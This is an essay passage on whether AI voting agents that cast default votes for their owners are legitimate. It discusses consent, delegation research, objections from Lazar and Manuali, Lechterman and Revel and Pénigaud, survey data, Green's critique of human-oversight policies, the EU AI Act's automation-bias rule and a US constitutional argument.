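Simmons's standard for consent is strict, and he concludes that only a small minority of citizens in most modern states have consented to their government. He denies that voting in an election is normally a sign of consent, because most voters don't intend to consent to anything when they vote. So if default votes are illegitimate merely because owners haven't consented to each one, then nearly everything parliaments do is illegitimate for the same reason.

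In some respects Ana has more control over her agent than over a member of parliament, because she can override it on one question and dismiss it without waiting for an election. Gudiño-Rosero contrasts a single AI politician that listens to everyone with augmented democracy, in which each citizen controls her own agent. Many citizens currently don't vote, and an agent that is usually right would give them some influence. A right to override might also affect decisions even when few people use it, much as the threat of a referendum can make Swiss lawmakers compromise.

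Still, a delegated vote isn't always better than no vote. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites an experiment in which delegation did worse than both universal voting and abstention. The paper adds that participants find it hard to judge potential delegates and that delegation concentrates influence. A personal agent votes for only one person, so it avoids this concentration unless many agents share a model and its mistakes. But Ana may find an agent even harder to judge than a neighbour she has known for years.

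Lazar and Manuali accept that well-designed agents could represent people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. Their objections concern what else democratic politics achieves:

- **Accepting defeat.** Losers have a reason to accept a result if they can see that the procedure was fair, and Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI representation can give them one. This is a stronger objection to a language model that writes a group's decision than to default votes, which anyone can add up. But the losing side in Ana's association still couldn't tell whether 51 members wanted the sale or 51 agents thought they did.
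- **Taking part.** People develop civic virtue by participating, and they can't do that through an agent. The loss is smaller for someone who would otherwise have stayed at home.
- **Changing one's mind.** An agent trained on old survey answers treats its owner's preferences as fixed. Updating it regularly would help, but its owner would still miss the chance to be persuaded by people she disagrees with.
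- **Exposing errors.** Political rivals bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. A human opponent of the sale has a reason to find and publicise facts that the official papers leave out, such as the tenants' eviction. Lazar and Manuali suggest that agents would need a virtual political sphere of their own to reproduce this.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman discusses Hidalgo's proposal, which he describes as having agents negotiate laws with one another. He points out that, besides voting, elected politicians negotiate compromises, sit on committees and meet the people a law would affect. Because they compete for approval, they are in principle accountable to all their constituents equally, whereas direct democracy may favour citizens with more education and free time. He also objects that the proposal neglects public debate, in which people test their preferences against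 other people's reasons.

Lechterman ends by suggesting that people might feel alienated from a world they didn't help make, even if AI governed it in their interests. He says it is unclear how much weight this deserves, and that many people might give up some of their say for much less injustice. He doesn't conclude that elected politicians are better.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* against replacing votes with AI summaries of what a group thinks. Their argument isn't aimed at personal voting agents, so only some of it applies here. They say legitimacy requires informed consent to rules everyone can understand, and that one person, one vote meets this requirement. An association that counts default votes still follows that rule, but its members may not understand how their agents reached those votes.

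Their point about accountability applies more directly. People can later hold a politician to the reasons she gives for a vote. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. Ana's agent may give her a good explanation of its vote for the sale, but it could have explained a vote against the sale just as fluently, and it bears no responsibility for either. The association's rules could make the company that supplies the agent bear some responsibility.

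Revel and Pénigaud also defend the distance between citizens and those who represent them. As long as people see a representative as someone else, they can say she has misjudged them. If a system claims to embody what the people want, anyone who objects seems to be contradicting herself. The committee puts Ana in this position when it tells her the vote was hers. It would be more honest to say that the agent voted on her behalf, possibly wrongly, and that the rules still required the association to count the vote.

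### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked people how they would most like their community's decisions to be handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them and 8.4% chose a human who does so, while 49.7% preferred an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. The published summary doesn't include the choices of the remaining 38%.

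People were more open to AI help with presenting their views. 30.6% were at least somewhat comfortable with an AI generating their arguments and 26.6% with an AI representing them, but only 9.5% with an AI attending a meeting in their place. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3.7%, which measures people's first choice and so leaves out anyone who would happily use a voting agent but would rather decide for themselves.

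None of the published results concerns an agent whose vote its owner can override. Some respondents may have taken "an AI deciding on their behalf" to mean one system that governs the whole community. The survey is also hard to use against AI agents in particular, because the figure for human decision-makers was only 8.4%. If that doesn't make elected councils illegitimate, the 3.7% for AI can't by itself make default votes illegitimate.

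The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Two-thirds were under 35. The organisation says the group was unusually urban and digitally engaged and doesn't represent any country. If everyone answered the main question, the 3.7% is about 41 people.

Support for AI decision-making can vary greatly with the wording of the question. Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Respondents to that survey were comparing AI with politicians they may dislike, whereas those in the later one could choose to decide for themselves. In the later survey, 36.6% still agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, so many people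 evidently care about more than the quality of the decision.

### When a right to object protects the company

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can make matters worse. Governments often justify using an algorithm by requiring an official to supervise it. If officials can't supervise it well, the requirement creates a false sense of security about a flawed system and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

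A right to override could have the same effect. The company that built the agents could answer any complaint about a misvote by saying that the owner had 48 hours to object. It could give that answer more often if its notices were poor, because more owners would miss the deadline.

Three good replies to this comparison support keeping Ana's right to override, but they don't show that the right makes the agents accurate enough to use. First, Green writes about officials who supervise decisions about other people, whereas Ana supervises votes cast in her own name and knows more about her own wishes than any official would. Second, she can refuse to have an agent, while someone applying for a public benefit usually can't refuse the agency's algorithm. Third, her overrides correct some votes, so removing the right would leave her worse off.

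Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Ana's association could follow the same steps by testing the agents with blind checks, measuring how many misvotes owners catch, and having members vote in person on whether to allow default votes. Some members wouldn't read that evidence either, but they would have to pay attention once instead of 520 times a year.

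### What European and American law might require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses weak supervision by requiring developers of high-risk systems, whom the Act calls providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable these overseers to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU legislation to name a cognitive bias.

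An agent that votes in public elections would probably count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Every misvote would count against any claim by a company that its agent influences nothing because it only carries out its owner's wishes. Ana's agent is different because "election or referendum" probably doesn't include a private association's vote on selling a building, or a vote at a shareholder meeting.

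Even for a public vote, it isn't obvious who would be responsible for oversight. The Act also places duties on deployers, the people or organisations that use a system, who must assign competent people to oversee it. But its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, which seems to describe a citizen with her own voting agent. The developer would still have its duty under Article 14, but nobody would have to make sure the citizen could supervise the agent. If a public authority ran the agents for citizens, it could be the deployer.

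The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them. For the uses in Annex III, they now begin on 2 December 2027.

The duty is also modest, since it only requires developers to enable awareness of automation bias. Such warnings gave only patchy protection in Skitka's flight experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias depends on the person and the organisation too, and the developer controls neither. They want the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

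They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that bias distorted a decision may require knowing what the right decision was. With voting agents, though, a blind check can establish the right decision when the owner has a settled view.

In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, law professor Frazier asks whether the US Constitution would allow votes cast by AI agents. Frazier imagines a state that lets an AI clone fill in a voter's ballot. Turnout reaches nearly 90%, with clones casting about a third of the votes, and a losing candidate for the House of Representatives sues. The state points out that it has authority over how elections are run, that no federal law bans AI agents, and that proxy voting was fairly common in colonial America. The clone's developers compare it to searching online for advice on how to vote. The candidate replies that the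 founders wouldn't have accepted a vote without the voter's active involvement.

Frazier believes the Constitution forbids counting any vote that a human hasn't explicitly cast. This is one scholar's reading, from a short opinion article that cites no court decision settling the point. If he is right, a default vote would be invalid in an American public election however long the override window was, because the owner's silence isn't an explicit act. An agent could still recommend a vote or prepare a ballot for the owner to submit. His reading wouldn't affect votes in Ana's association or by ExxonMobil's shareholders, because those aren't public elections.
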